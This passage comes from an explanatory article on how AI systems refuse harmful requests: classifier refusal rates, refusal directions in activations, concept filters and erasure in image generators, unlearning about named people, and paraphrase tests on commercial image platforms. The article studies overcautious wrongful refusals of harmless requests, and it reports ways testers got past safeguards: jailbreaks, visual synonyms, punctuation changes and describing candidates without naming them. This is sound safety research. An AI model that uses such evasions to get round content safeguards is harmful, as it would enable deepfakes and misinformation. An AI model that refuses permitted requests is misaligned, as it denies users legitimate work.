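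On a like-for-like basis, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic to 0.05%. The 0.073% figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who rebuilt the older design for their own comparison. Anthropic describes an 87% fall, measured from 0.38%. The exchange classifier on its own refused less traffic than the final system.

Red-teamers found 13 serious failures in the original design, then two, five and one in the three later designs. These counts suggest that reading the prompt and answer together helped, but they are too small to rank the three later designs. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's later account, they had found one in the first generation during a bug bounty.

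### Harm and refusal inside the model

The probe's success means a model's activations contain usable information about harm. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have looked at how that information is organised.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built an approximate copy of part of the model's workings from 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced how features influence one another and checked some of the results by suppressing features in the original model. In one example, Claude refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, because the mixture produces a toxic gas, but it will advertise either one alone. A blocklist could handle this case only if it included the combination.

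The researchers found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer hacking. These respond mostly to text like that used in pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of writing before it is trained to be an assistant. The specific features feed into general ones that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations between a user and an assistant. When the researchers built features from pretraining data alone, they found very few connected with refusal. They hypothesize that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general "harmful request" features, which trigger refusals.

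This evidence is limited because the tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The features behind refusals also formed several loose groups, so the mechanism is more complicated than a single switch. *Base LLMs refuse too* shows that some models can refuse harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may strengthen and redirect an existing tendency instead of creating one.

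Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at whether a model represents harm separately from its tendency to refuse. To find a direction for harm, they recorded the activations for many harmful and harmless instructions and averaged each group. The direction is the difference between the averages:

d = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

One simple way to classify a new request with activations a is to calculate (a − m) · d, where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive result means the request is closer to the harmful average. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), then d is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A request at (2.6, 0.4) scores 1.2, so it falls on the harmful side.

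Zhao and colleagues measured models' activations at the end of the user's instruction and again a few tokens later, after the markers that the chat format adds. At the first point, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, by whether the model went on to refuse it. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the first point and those for refused requests at the second.

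The researchers then shifted the activations for harmless requests along each direction, and either shift could make the model refuse. To separate the two effects, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Shifting along the harm direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one reader objected to this test because answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the refusal direction had arguably failed to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words typical of refusals. They also reported that the harm direction can vary between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent.

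Zhao and colleagues used this separation to build a detector from the harm information alone. Their detector, Latent Guard, is unrelated to the image-prompt filter of the same name. On harmful requests that had used persuasion to make the model Qwen2 comply, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. In these cases, the information needed to recognise the harm was often present in the model, but it did not lead to a refusal.

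### When a concept shrinks to a word

These findings help explain how a learned refusal can cover an unlisted case. The model learned about deception, forgery and reputational damage from its pretraining text. If refusal training connects those ideas to a general feature for harmful requests, a request for a faked arrest photo can trigger a refusal whoever the photo shows, even if the training examples include no one like the schoolteacher.

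The measured evidence that this training generalises is strongest for new wordings. Sharma and colleagues' automated tests included jailbreak styles missing from the training data, but every attempt was meant to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The tests show that the classifiers can recognise a known harm in an unfamiliar form, but not whether they can do the harder task of recognising a kind of harm absent from the training data.

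Training can also teach the wrong rule, because it rewards any rule that gives the right answers on the training examples. Suppose engineers label 1,000 requests, and in 990 of them, the harmful requests contain an alarming word such as "fake" or "arrest" and the harmless ones don't. A model can then be right 99% of the time by reacting only to those words, which researchers call a shortcut. Only the other ten requests, such as a harmful one in mild language or a harmless one about a fake moustache, push the model to learn a better rule.

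*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* attributes the poor performance of refusal training on unfamiliar attacks to shortcuts. It found that models trained directly to refuse came to rely on superficial cues, and that training them to reason from written guidelines helped them generalise better. Shortcuts would also explain why the two image generators tested by Cheng and colleagues refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

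Some of the problem remains even when a model is trained to reason from a policy. o3 had this training, but it still gave opposite responses to the same question worded two ways. When it refused, it cited the policy in its written reasoning. The policy was about what the user seemed to want, so the wording could still determine the outcome.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that some wrongful refusals have another cause. If a model represents a request as harmless but refuses anyway, it may be identifying harm correctly, and the fault may lie in how that representation affects the response. Training on more examples of harmful content would not necessarily fix this. The model would also need training on answering harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals.

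The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to add examples that contain alarming words but no actual harm, or the reverse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier, has a constitution in which each rule describes both the behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to protect, such as journalism or support for victims. Its developers use these rules to generate harmless requests that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

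Training a classifier on harmless examples also helps it catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that including the permitted side of the constitution improved robustness against jailbreaks by more than 40%. This is probably because once a classifier gives ordinary chemistry questions low scores, engineers can lower its threshold to catch more attacks without refusing more of those questions.

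Training examples near the boundary of a forbidden concept help only if they are labeled correctly. Sharma and colleagues left some automatically generated "benign" examples out of the training data for their later classifiers because the examples were so similar to forbidden content that they made the data ambiguous. The researchers also got better results by starting from a model with no previous safety training. A model that has already learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, has to unlearn that before it can follow a narrower rule.

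A model can also learn to rely on names instead of the concept. If every faked photo in the training data shows a politician or a film star, the model may learn to refuse only when the person is famous. It would block the faked photo of the senator and allow the one of the schoolteacher, just as the blocklist did. Adding the schoolteacher's name would not be enough to fix this. The engineers would first have to notice the gap, then add training examples that show many ordinary people.

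## Designs that mix lists with learned concepts

Engineers have also built systems that combine a list with a learned model. Some compare each request or image with a list of concepts by meaning instead of spelling. Others use a list to decide what to remove from a model or what to train it to refuse. Somebody still has to write the list, so the schoolteacher example is as good a test of these designs as it was of the ordinary blocklist.

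### Comparing images with stored concepts

The image generator Stable Diffusion came with such a filter in 2022. Its developers wrote 17 short texts about forbidden content and ran them through CLIP, a model that turns both texts and images into embeddings and places a picture near a text that describes it. The filter stores the 17 embeddings. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed what happens next. The filter runs each finished image through CLIP and computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding v and each stored embedding c:

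cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| |c|).

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, and the rule is:

Refuse the image if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any concept i.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and a stored concept is at (3, 4) with a threshold of 0.9. An image at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so the filter blocks it. An image at (0, 5) has a similarity of 20/25, or 0.8, so it passes. The filter also stores some "special care" concepts, and an image close to one of these lowers the thresholds for the other 17. If that lowered this concept's threshold to 0.75, the filter would block the second image too.

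This list covers far more than a list of names of the same length, because it applies to anyone, though only for the kinds of harm it includes. A sexual image of the schoolteacher should match the same entries as one of the actor, since the filter doesn't need to identify either person. But Rando and colleagues found that the filter checked for sexual content and not for violence, and a faked arrest photo of anyone would also have passed.

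Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps in the two image filters they tested. One of them, Q16, also compares an image with a fixed set of stored embeddings, according to *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026). Q16 cut the share of prompts that produced a risky image from 84.6% to 36.5% for weapons and conflict, but only from 97.6% to 83.4% for explicit pornography. The other filter, NSFW-I, cut the share to 17.2% for pornography but only to 81.6% for weapons and conflict.

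Stable Diffusion's filter also lacked one of the main advantages of a list, that people can read it. A proposed model card, Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, describes the concepts as intentionally hidden. *DiffGuard* (2024) points out that the developers supplied the embeddings without identifying the concepts behind them. Users saw only a black picture, as Boykis (2022) did while trying to illustrate a blog post about embeddings. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which introduced the steering method SLD, judged the filter suitable for warning users but did not use it to score its images because the false-positive rate was too high for that purpose.

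### Training the comparison

In *Latent Guard* (2024), Liu, Khakzar and colleagues built a filter that checks prompts against an adjustable list of concepts. CLIP's embedding of a prompt also represents words unrelated to a forbidden concept, so they trained a small extra network to pick out the relevant part.

To make the training data, the researchers had a language model write a harmful prompt around each concept, such as "a man gets murdered" for murder. The model then removed the harm and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, which gave "a man gets kissed". The full data set, CoPro, has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. The researchers trained on 578 of the concepts and kept 145 for testing.

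The network reads a prompt together with one concept at a time and gives more weight to the words related to that concept. Training then pulls the concept's embedding c towards that of the matching harmful prompt u. It pushes c away from the harmless twin and from the other prompts in the same batch, which are the negatives n. With s for a scaled similarity, the usual form of this contrastive loss is:

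loss = −log( e^s(c,u) / (e^s(c,u) + Σ e^s(c,n)) ).

Suppose there is one negative, and both it and the harmful prompt have a similarity of 2 to the concept. The loss is then 0.69. If training lowers the negative's similarity to 0, the loss falls to 0.13. The safe versions of the harmful prompts matter a great deal because they differ from the originals in little except the harm. When the researchers left them out of training, the chance that a harmful prompt containing a synonym would score above a harmless prompt fell from 91% to 61%.

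The filter applies a similarity threshold, as Stable Diffusion's does. The owner can add or remove concepts without retraining. The table gives the share of prompts that each method classified correctly. Half the prompts were harmful, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Training concepts, listed word | Training concepts, synonym | New concepts, listed word | New concepts, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
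| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 57.2% |
| Language model without a list | 74.7% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 82.4% |

Latent Guard did almost as well on concepts it had not been trained on, and its score fell only about four points when a synonym replaced the listed word. On new concepts, the word list did slightly better than Latent Guard when the prompt used the exact word, but no better than guessing when it used a synonym.

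The 145 "new" concepts were absent from training, but the researchers added them all to the filter's list before the test, so these results don't show how the filter handles unlisted concepts. A separate experiment tested this by shortening the list. On Unsafe Diffusion, a set of prompts from another source, Latent Guard was right 79.4% of the time with its full list of 578 concepts, 60% with a random half of the list, and 54.8% with a tenth. An ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same architecture and training prompts, but no list, was right 73.7% of the time. Comparing prompts with a list therefore helped when the list was complete, but Latent Guard did worse than the plain classifier when half the entries were missing.

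Liu and colleagues suggest that an owner could add the name of a new US president to the list after an election. However, they tested kinds of harm, and matching a name by meaning is a different problem because the text encoder would need to have learned enough about the person to connect a description with the name. The rule also checks only whether a listed concept is present, so an entry for Zoë Marsh would block the school poster along with the faked photo.

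Broad matching can block harmless prompts even when the listed concepts are kinds of harm. In a later test, Latent Guard refused 13.53% of a sample of harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) tries to make the comparison more stable by checking a prompt against whole sets of harmful and benign concepts. A request for a kitchen knife, for example, might be fairly close to violence but closer to cooking.

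### Moving a prompt to a safe one nearby

The figure of 13.53% comes from Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*. Their own method looks for the closest safe prompt and uses that instead of refusing. They measure how far a rewrite c′ is from the original prompt c by the angle between their embeddings:

d(c, c′) = arccos(cos(φ(c), φ(c′))),

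where φ turns a prompt into an embedding. A language model proposes rewrites and gives each one a risk score û between 0 and 1. With a tolerance τ and a penalty weight α, the method picks the prompt with the lowest value of:

J = d(c, c′) + α · max(û − τ, 0).

Suppose τ is 0.1 and α is 2. The original prompt has a risk of 0.9, so its J is 0 + 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. A light rewrite at a distance of 0.3 with a risk of 0.5 has a J of 1.1. A heavier rewrite at a distance of 0.6 with a risk of 0.05 has a J of 0.6, the lowest of the three, so the method chooses it. If the original prompt's risk had been within the tolerance, its J would have been 0 and the method would have left it unchanged.

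The system then generates an image, and a second model checks it. If the image fails, the system tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The published algorithm returns its last image even if every attempt fails, so a commercial service would still need to refuse at that point.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced an inappropriate image from 51% to 4% on the main test set, and from 36% to 6% and 52% to 4% on two others. With Latent Guard, the shares were 6%, 16% and 10%. The method also left 97.7% of harmless captions unchanged, compared with 25.9% for POSI, an earlier rewriting system, so users with permitted requests would get the wrong picture much less often.

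Because this method doesn't rely on a list, it can handle an unlisted case if the language model or the image checker detects the problem. However, the evaluation could easily miss failures on such cases because it counted inappropriate images with Q16 and a nudity detector. Both would be unlikely to flag a convincing faked photo of the schoolteacher receiving an award.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

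Concept erasure changes the generator itself. If engineers want to stop Stable Diffusion from drawing Senator Marsh, they can fine-tune the model until her name has the same effect as a generic phrase such as "a woman", or no effect at all. The same method can make an artist's name equivalent to "a painting". A faster approach calculates the new weights directly.

UCE, one of the direct methods, edits the matrices that carry information from the words of the prompt into the picture. If W is the old matrix and W′ the new one, UCE chooses W′ to minimise:

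Σ |W′e − We*|² + Σ |W′p − Wp|².

The first sum covers each embedding e to erase, paired with its replacement e*, and the second covers each embedding p whose effect should stay the same. The engineers therefore supply one list of things to erase and another of things to protect. The calculation can also change anything on neither list, by an amount the engineers don't specify.

This edit can erase too much or too little. Suppose the erased name is at (1, 0) and a protected name, which the edit leaves unchanged, is at (0, 1). Multiplying by a matrix is linear, so a similar name at (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of the change meant for the erased name, and the model may lose the ability to draw that person too. A nickname for the erased person at (0.2, 0.98) receives only 20%, so the model may still draw her when a user types it.

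In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured both problems for six erasure methods. They generated four images for each of 5,056 prompts, which covered 79 kinds of object in various sizes, colours and materials. Before erasure, about 93% of the images meant to show a target object did so. Afterwards, 23–34% still did, depending on the method. For things the model was supposed to keep, the share of correct images fell from 92% to 53–67%, with the largest losses among the erased object's closest neighbours. Whichever method the researchers used to erase "blue couch", the model could not produce a blue chair afterwards.

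Erasing a broad category usually didn't stop its members from being generated. With "vehicle" erased, 92–95% of the images requested by type, such as cars and buses, still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% before. Erasure worked best for indoor objects, where the figure fell from 86% to 57–62%. Erasing the variations of an object one after another worked better than erasing them all at once, but this requires listing the members of the category, which using a concept was meant to avoid.

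Erasing an object also made the model more likely to apply that object's properties to another one. In one case, the model removed a wooden bench and produced a wooden bird. When a prompt asked for two objects and gave one of them a colour, size or material, the unedited model wrongly applied it to the other object in 35% of images. After the researchers erased the object that was given the property, the rate rose to 52–61%.

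Saha and colleagues left people out of their test, so it doesn't measure how often erasing one politician damages images of another. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes prompts about political figures and copyrighted characters. The table shows how often risky prompts still produced a risky image under nine defences inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last two columns appear to cover cartoon characters and political figures, since their starting rates match the rates for those groups elsewhere in the benchmark.

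| Defence | What it does | Pornography | Violence | Copyright | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.6% | 74.2% | 82.6% | 91.4% |
| NP | Steers generation | 85.9% | 24.5% | 56.7% | 66.2% |
| SLD | Steers generation | 87.4% | 17.9% | 64.6% | 64.4% |
| Safree | Steers generation | 87.9% | 23.2% | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| UCE | Edits weights directly | 61.8% | 37.5% | 54.5% | 23.9% |
| RECE | Edits weights directly | 39.9% | 20.0% | No result | No result |
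| SPEED | Edits weights directly | 67.0% | 36.4% | 85.4% | 20.1% |
| SafetyDPO | Fine-tunes | 46.0% | 18.1% | No result | No result |
| MACE | Fine-tunes | 19.0% | 1.1% | 28.1% | 0.5% |
| TRCE | Fine-tunes | 3.2% | 11.4% | 15.7% | 5.9% |

For political figures, changing the weights worked far better than steering. Copyright was harder, and SPEED left slightly more failures than no defence. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of copyrighted images, since even one character can appear in many forms. MACE almost eliminated images of political figures, but its harmless images matched their prompts much less well, scoring 25.7, compared with 31 for the original model and 30.8 for TRCE.

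The researchers also tested filters outside the model on the same benchmark. The keyword list had failure rates of 2.3% for logos, 3% for cartoon characters and 17.8% for political figures. NSFW-T, the learned text filter, had rates of 62.7%, 58.8% and 30.7%. But the researchers had put every name from the test prompts into these parts of the keyword list, and no real list of people or brands can be that complete. Combining all four filters lowered the average failure rate to 8.9%, from 11.9% for the keyword list alone.

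Some loss of safe images may be hard to avoid when a defence changes the whole model. Lee and colleagues prove that the unsafe rate for a prompt cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new outputs, which is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities of producing an image in any given set. Cutting the rate from 51% to 4% therefore requires a distance of at least 0.47. This change is intended for harmful prompts, and the theorem doesn't require any change for harmless ones, but editing shared weights can easily affect both.

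Erasure covers unlisted people about as poorly as a blocklist does. If developers erase one senator from a model but not another, the model will normally keep drawing the second. If it can no longer draw him, that is an unintended result of where his name lies relative to the first senator's in the model's representations.

### Refusing questions about listed people

A similar problem arises when a language model has memorised facts about a person who wants them kept private. A developer could block the person's name, as OpenAI did in ChatGPT, or train the model to refuse questions about that person. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried the second approach in *Learning to Refuse*.

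The researchers built a data set of 2,492 people from Wikipedia, with 20 questions and answers about each. Their model, Llama 3 8B, answered at least 80% of the questions correctly for 466 of them. The researchers wanted the model to refuse questions about a tenth of the 466 and keep answering questions about the rest. They trained on half of each person's questions and tested on the other half, so a good score required the model to protect the person and not just the particular facts in the training data.

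Earlier work had trained models to answer "I don't know". Liu, Zhu and colleagues put the person's name into the refusal instead, to teach the model whom it was protecting. They also took questions about other people and swapped in the protected name. Two scores measure the result:

Forget score = 1 − (accuracy on protected people after training / accuracy before)

Retain score = accuracy on everyone else after training / accuracy before

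| Refusal used in training | Safeguard for other people | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | None | 96.5% | 3.2% |
| Refusal with the name | None | 100% | 0.1% |
| "I don't know" | Keep outputs close to the original model's | 96.2% | 52.0% |
| Refusal with the name | Keep outputs close to the original model's | 93.7% | 67.8% |
| "I don't know" | Also train on correct answers | 89.7% | 60.6% |
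| Refusal with the name | Also train on correct answers | 81.1% | 76.3% |

Without a safeguard, the model stopped answering correctly about almost anyone. With a safeguard, putting the name in the refusal helped, but the model still lost between a quarter and a third of its accuracy on other people. The forget score also counts a wrong answer as a success, so a high score doesn't always mean the model refused. A false statement about a protected person could be worse for them than a refusal.

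This design is meant to cover only listed people, since the retain score rewards the model for continuing to answer questions about unlisted ones. It also makes fewer distinctions than a concept-level privacy rule, because the model is meant to refuse every question about a listed person, even harmless ones. The researchers leave finer distinctions to future work. The experiment used people with Wikipedia pages whom the model had learned a lot about. These tended to be the more popular ones, so the results give only indirect evidence about private individuals.

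Later studies tested more closely where the effects of this kind of training stop. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) introduced a test that includes questions the model should still answer, about other things mentioned on a person's Wikipedia page, such as a town. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to forget topics instead of people and then asked it about neighbouring subjects. The model refused in 3.4% of 4,000 answers, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for questions near the forgotten space missions to 9% for those near the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes. These results suggest the spillover can be much smaller than in the 2024 experiment, though the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

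A refusal may also hide information without removing it from the model. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) checks for this by asking yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, as well as open ones, about people the model was meant to forget. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) argues that suppressing answers can leave a trace of the person in the model's internal activations, and tries to weaken that trace too. These methods don't help people whom nobody has thought to list. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) partly addresses this problem with a method for finding what a model has stored about a given person, so that a developer can build the list of facts to remove, but the person or a regulator still has to request it.

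### Removing a concept from the training data

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning a concept by removing examples of it from the training data, which requires a detector to find them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 ways to find ordinary pictures of children in collections of captioned images. The detectors included keyword lists of 2, 211 and 556 terms, software that estimates age from faces, and large language and vision models.

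The table shows the most sensitive detector of each type on 10,000 images of people that reviewers had labelled by hand.

| What the detector examines | Best detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | DeepSeek-V3, a language model | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image | LLaVA, a vision-language model | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Both | LLaVA with the caption, plus the longest keyword list | 93.9% | 35.0% |

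Captions often fail to mention a child who is in the picture, so even a strong language model missed about 40% of the cases when it saw only the caption. Adding the caption and the keyword list to the image model raised recall by six points but more than tripled the false-positive rate. On a second set of 2,000 images, the best combination found 92.4% of the children and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the other images. It paired Amazon's face-analysis service with DeepSeek-V3 and used no keyword list.

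At 93.9% recall, the best detector would still miss about 4.3 million images of children in a collection of a billion images. This assumes that 7% of the images show children, roughly the share in one of the collections studied.

The image detectors don't rely on children's names, so within the chosen concept they avoid the blocklist's problem of missing unlisted people. The developers still have to choose the concept before training begins. If they later find a kind of content they hadn't thought to remove, the model will already have learned it, and they will have to retrain the model or use one of the other methods.

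## Respelled and reworded requests

A user asking for the faked arrest photo of Senator Marsh can misspell her name, choose other words for the arrest, write in Swahili or describe her without naming her. The policy forbids the picture in every case. Paraphrase evasion means using different words, spellings or languages to ask for something forbidden. Unusual wording is not always an attempt to evade a filter, since people also make typing mistakes and write in their own languages.

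### What each change tests

| Change | What it tests in a blocklist | What it tests in a learned refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | Normalisation and approximate matching | Whether the model still recognises a word that has broken into unfamiliar tokens |
| Synonyms | Whether the list includes other words for the same thing | Whether training taught the concept or only its usual vocabulary |
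| Language | Whether the list includes the name in other scripts and grammatical forms | Whether a refusal learned mostly from English examples works in other languages |
| Indirect reference | Whether anyone thought to list the description | Whether the model can work out whom or what the user means |

A filter that looks only for "Zoë Marsh" still finds the name when the user rewords the rest of the request, but it can miss the name in another language, even when the user spells it correctly. Russian speakers write her name in Cyrillic, and Finnish adds grammatical endings to names, so a filter that matches only whole words can miss it.

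Rewording a request mainly tests safeguards that check the prompt. It affects a check on the finished image only if it changes what the generator draws.

### Eight politicians, 400 prompts

In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) measured the effect of rewording on three commercial image platforms. The Princeton researchers collected headlines from 31 high- and low-quality news sites so that their prompts would resemble real political discussion.

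They used 25 headlines for each of eight politicians: Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and four Democrats who were then possible running mates for Harris (Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear). Some of the possible running mates had appeared in too few headlines, so the researchers substituted their names into headlines about Harris. All 25 Walz headlines were made this way.

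GPT-4o turned each headline into a request for a photograph and then reworded the request, which gave 200 pairs of prompts. The researchers sent all 400 prompts to each platform once a week for 18 weeks, from early August to the end of November 2024. Each platform received 7,200 requests.

| | OpenAI | Stability AI | StarryAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 17.0% | 14.8% | 0% |
| Same decision on both wordings | 80% | 99% | 100% |
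| When one wording was blocked, the other was too | 25% | 96% | No blocks |

Overall agreement between two wordings can mislead, because a platform that blocks nothing, like StarryAI, always scores 100%. The last row is more informative and shows a large difference between OpenAI and Stability AI.

OpenAI probably blocked paraphrases of blocked prompts more often than the reported 25%. That figure looks close to chance, because a platform that blocked 17% of prompts at random would also block 17% of the paraphrases of blocked prompts. The study describes the 25% as a conditional probability, but it fits the other published figures only if it is the share of pairs with at least one block in which OpenAI blocked both prompts. That would mean about 245 pairs with two blocks and 735 with one, so roughly 40% of blocked prompts had a blocked paraphrase. The same correction raises Stability AI's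 figure only from 96% to 98%.

Greene and colleagues think OpenAI's automatic prompt rewriting probably explains its low consistency. Every prompt in the study named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten prompts still did, and most of those used "Vance" as a first name. Otherwise the rewritten prompts stayed close in meaning to the originals, and the average cosine similarity between their embeddings never fell below 0.92. OpenAI returned no rewritten prompt when it blocked a request, so these figures cover only the requests it allowed.

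OpenAI's decisions also varied when the wording stayed the same. About 82% of the prompts that it blocked at least once got through in more than half of the weeks. The researchers sent each prompt only once a week, so they could not measure how often decisions on an identical prompt would change within a week. Differences in wording may therefore not explain all of the disagreement between paraphrases.

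Inconsistent blocking also mattered less at OpenAI than it would have elsewhere, because OpenAI usually rewrote the paraphrases it allowed into requests for an unnamed politician before they reached its image model. Greene and colleagues conclude that this rewriting limited the system's usefulness for political deepfakes, although they measured only blocking and rewriting and did not score the images.

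### Why a name filter looks consistent

Stability AI blocked almost none of the prompts until late October. About two weeks before the election, its blocking rate jumped to roughly 64%, 85 times the rate of the week before, and stayed high until two weeks after the election. *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, a summary from the researchers' school, Princeton SPIA, says the company never announced the change. Nearly all of Stability AI's blocks came from these four weeks, so its 96% consistency mostly reflects its behavior around the election.

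During that period, Stability AI blocked 96% of the prompts about politicians on a presidential ticket and 31.5% of the prompts about the other politicians. OpenAI blocked 14.5% and 14%, respectively.

Stability AI's filter most likely responded to the candidates' names. This is an inference, because the researchers could not inspect the filter, but Princeton SPIA also describes one of the platforms as blocking prompts by name. The paraphrases that Greene and colleagues print change the adjectives and verbs but keep the politicians' names, so a filter that responds only to names would block both versions or neither.

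A name filter could also explain some of the blocks on politicians who were not on a ticket. The preprint by Greene and colleagues includes a prompt about Mark Kelly that also mentions Trump, and a filter for Trump's name would block it. As with Hoag and colleagues' results, though, a learned classifier could have produced much the same pattern.

Stability AI blocked the same two prompts in all 18 weeks, including the weeks when it allowed almost everything else. Both came from headlines about Democratic politicians and contained words related to sex. A separate filter for sexual content probably caught them, even though neither prompt asked for a sexual image.

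High consistency in this study doesn't show that Stability AI's filter would catch a misspelled name or a description, because the paraphrases weren't designed to test either. The filter may have been consistent mainly because the paraphrases changed the parts of the prompt that it ignored.

Test results also depend on the date. A researcher testing Stability AI in mid-October would have concluded that it barely moderated images of politicians, but would have reached the opposite conclusion two weeks later.

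### Midjourney before and after its name block

Midjourney, another image generator, began blocking the names of Joe Biden and Donald Trump between two rounds of tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In the first round, in February 2024, the group tried 40 prompts about the US election on four tools. Half asked for images of Biden or Trump in compromising situations, and the rest asked for scenes such as election fraud or intimidation at polling places.

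The testers tried each prompt as written and then made five attempts with modified versions. They counted a prompt as a failure if any attempt produced a realistic and misleading image. Midjourney failed on 65% of all prompts and on 65% of the 20 prompts about the candidates. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator produced no misleading images of either candidate.

The measure reflects the image generator's quality as well as its safeguards. Stability AI's DreamStudio rarely refused a prompt but failed on only 35% of them, because many of its images contained obvious errors.

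Midjourney started blocking images of Biden and Trump in March. O'Brien (2024), in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, reports that Associated Press journalists asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands at the beach and received a warning about a banned prompt. When they tried again, a second warning said they had triggered an abuse alert. The week before, users could still make pictures of Biden eating ice cream. A rule against deception probably wouldn't cover pictures like these, so the new block appears to have targeted the names. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, called the block temporary.

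The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024) gives the results of a second round, published in June. This time the group tested only Midjourney and ChatGPT, with different prompts about Biden, Trump and four European leaders.

| | First round, before the block | Second round, after the block |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Biden, Trump and voting scenes | Biden, Trump and four European leaders |
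| Midjourney failures, all prompts | 65% | 40% |
| Midjourney failures, Biden and Trump | 65% | 50% |
| ChatGPT failures, all prompts | 28% | 3.3% |

The prompts changed between rounds, so the fall from 65% to 50% doesn't measure how well the block worked. For example, ChatGPT's failure rate appears to have dropped by almost nine-tenths, but all its failures in the first round involved voting scenes, and the second round had no voting scenes. On images of politicians, its failure rate rose from zero to 3.3%.

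A comparison within the second round avoids some of this problem. Midjourney failed on 50% of the prompts about Biden and Trump and 40% overall, so its failure rate for the four European leaders must have been below 40%. It was therefore easier to get misleading images of Biden and Trump, whose names Midjourney had promised to block, than of the other four. Perhaps the model was trained on more pictures of them and produced more convincing likenesses, or their prompts were easier.

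Midjourney blocked some prompts but accepted them after the testers changed only the punctuation. Normalisation can usually fix this weakness. Other prompts got through by describing the candidates without naming them.

### Visual synonyms

Learned prompt filters can also miss requests that avoid the expected words. In 2023, OpenAI reported that early versions of DALL·E 3 were vulnerable to "visual synonyms", harmless words that produce images the company's policy restricts. A visual synonym need not be close in meaning to the word it replaces, because things with unrelated names can look alike in a picture.

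This is a problem for any filter that reads only the prompt. A blocklist would need an entry for the substitute, which is an ordinary word with many harmless uses. A text classifier would have to predict what the picture will look like. OpenAI called visual synonyms a weakness of input classifiers and a reason to use several layers of protection.

OpenAI's tests on images of public figures suggest how much the later layers add. The company used 500 prompts that it had found likely to produce a public figure, all taken from its trial with early users. These prompts generally asked for public figures less explicitly than those OpenAI had written for another test. With the full set of safeguards, ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the 500 prompts. The image-generation component, which includes the check on finished images, refused another 29%. Only 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest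 produced pictures without one.

Almost half the refusals therefore came after ChatGPT had let the request through. Some of those requests might have produced harmless pictures without the later checks, so the 29% doesn't measure how many violations were prevented.

### Rewording requests to text models

OpenAI's o3 gave opposite responses to two wordings of one technical question. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined how common such inconsistency is in five other models from 2024 and 2025. They rewrote each of 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks in four ways: as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model received the same text.

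Another model, Claude, judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful request. Its judgements closely matched a person's labels for 185 of the answers.

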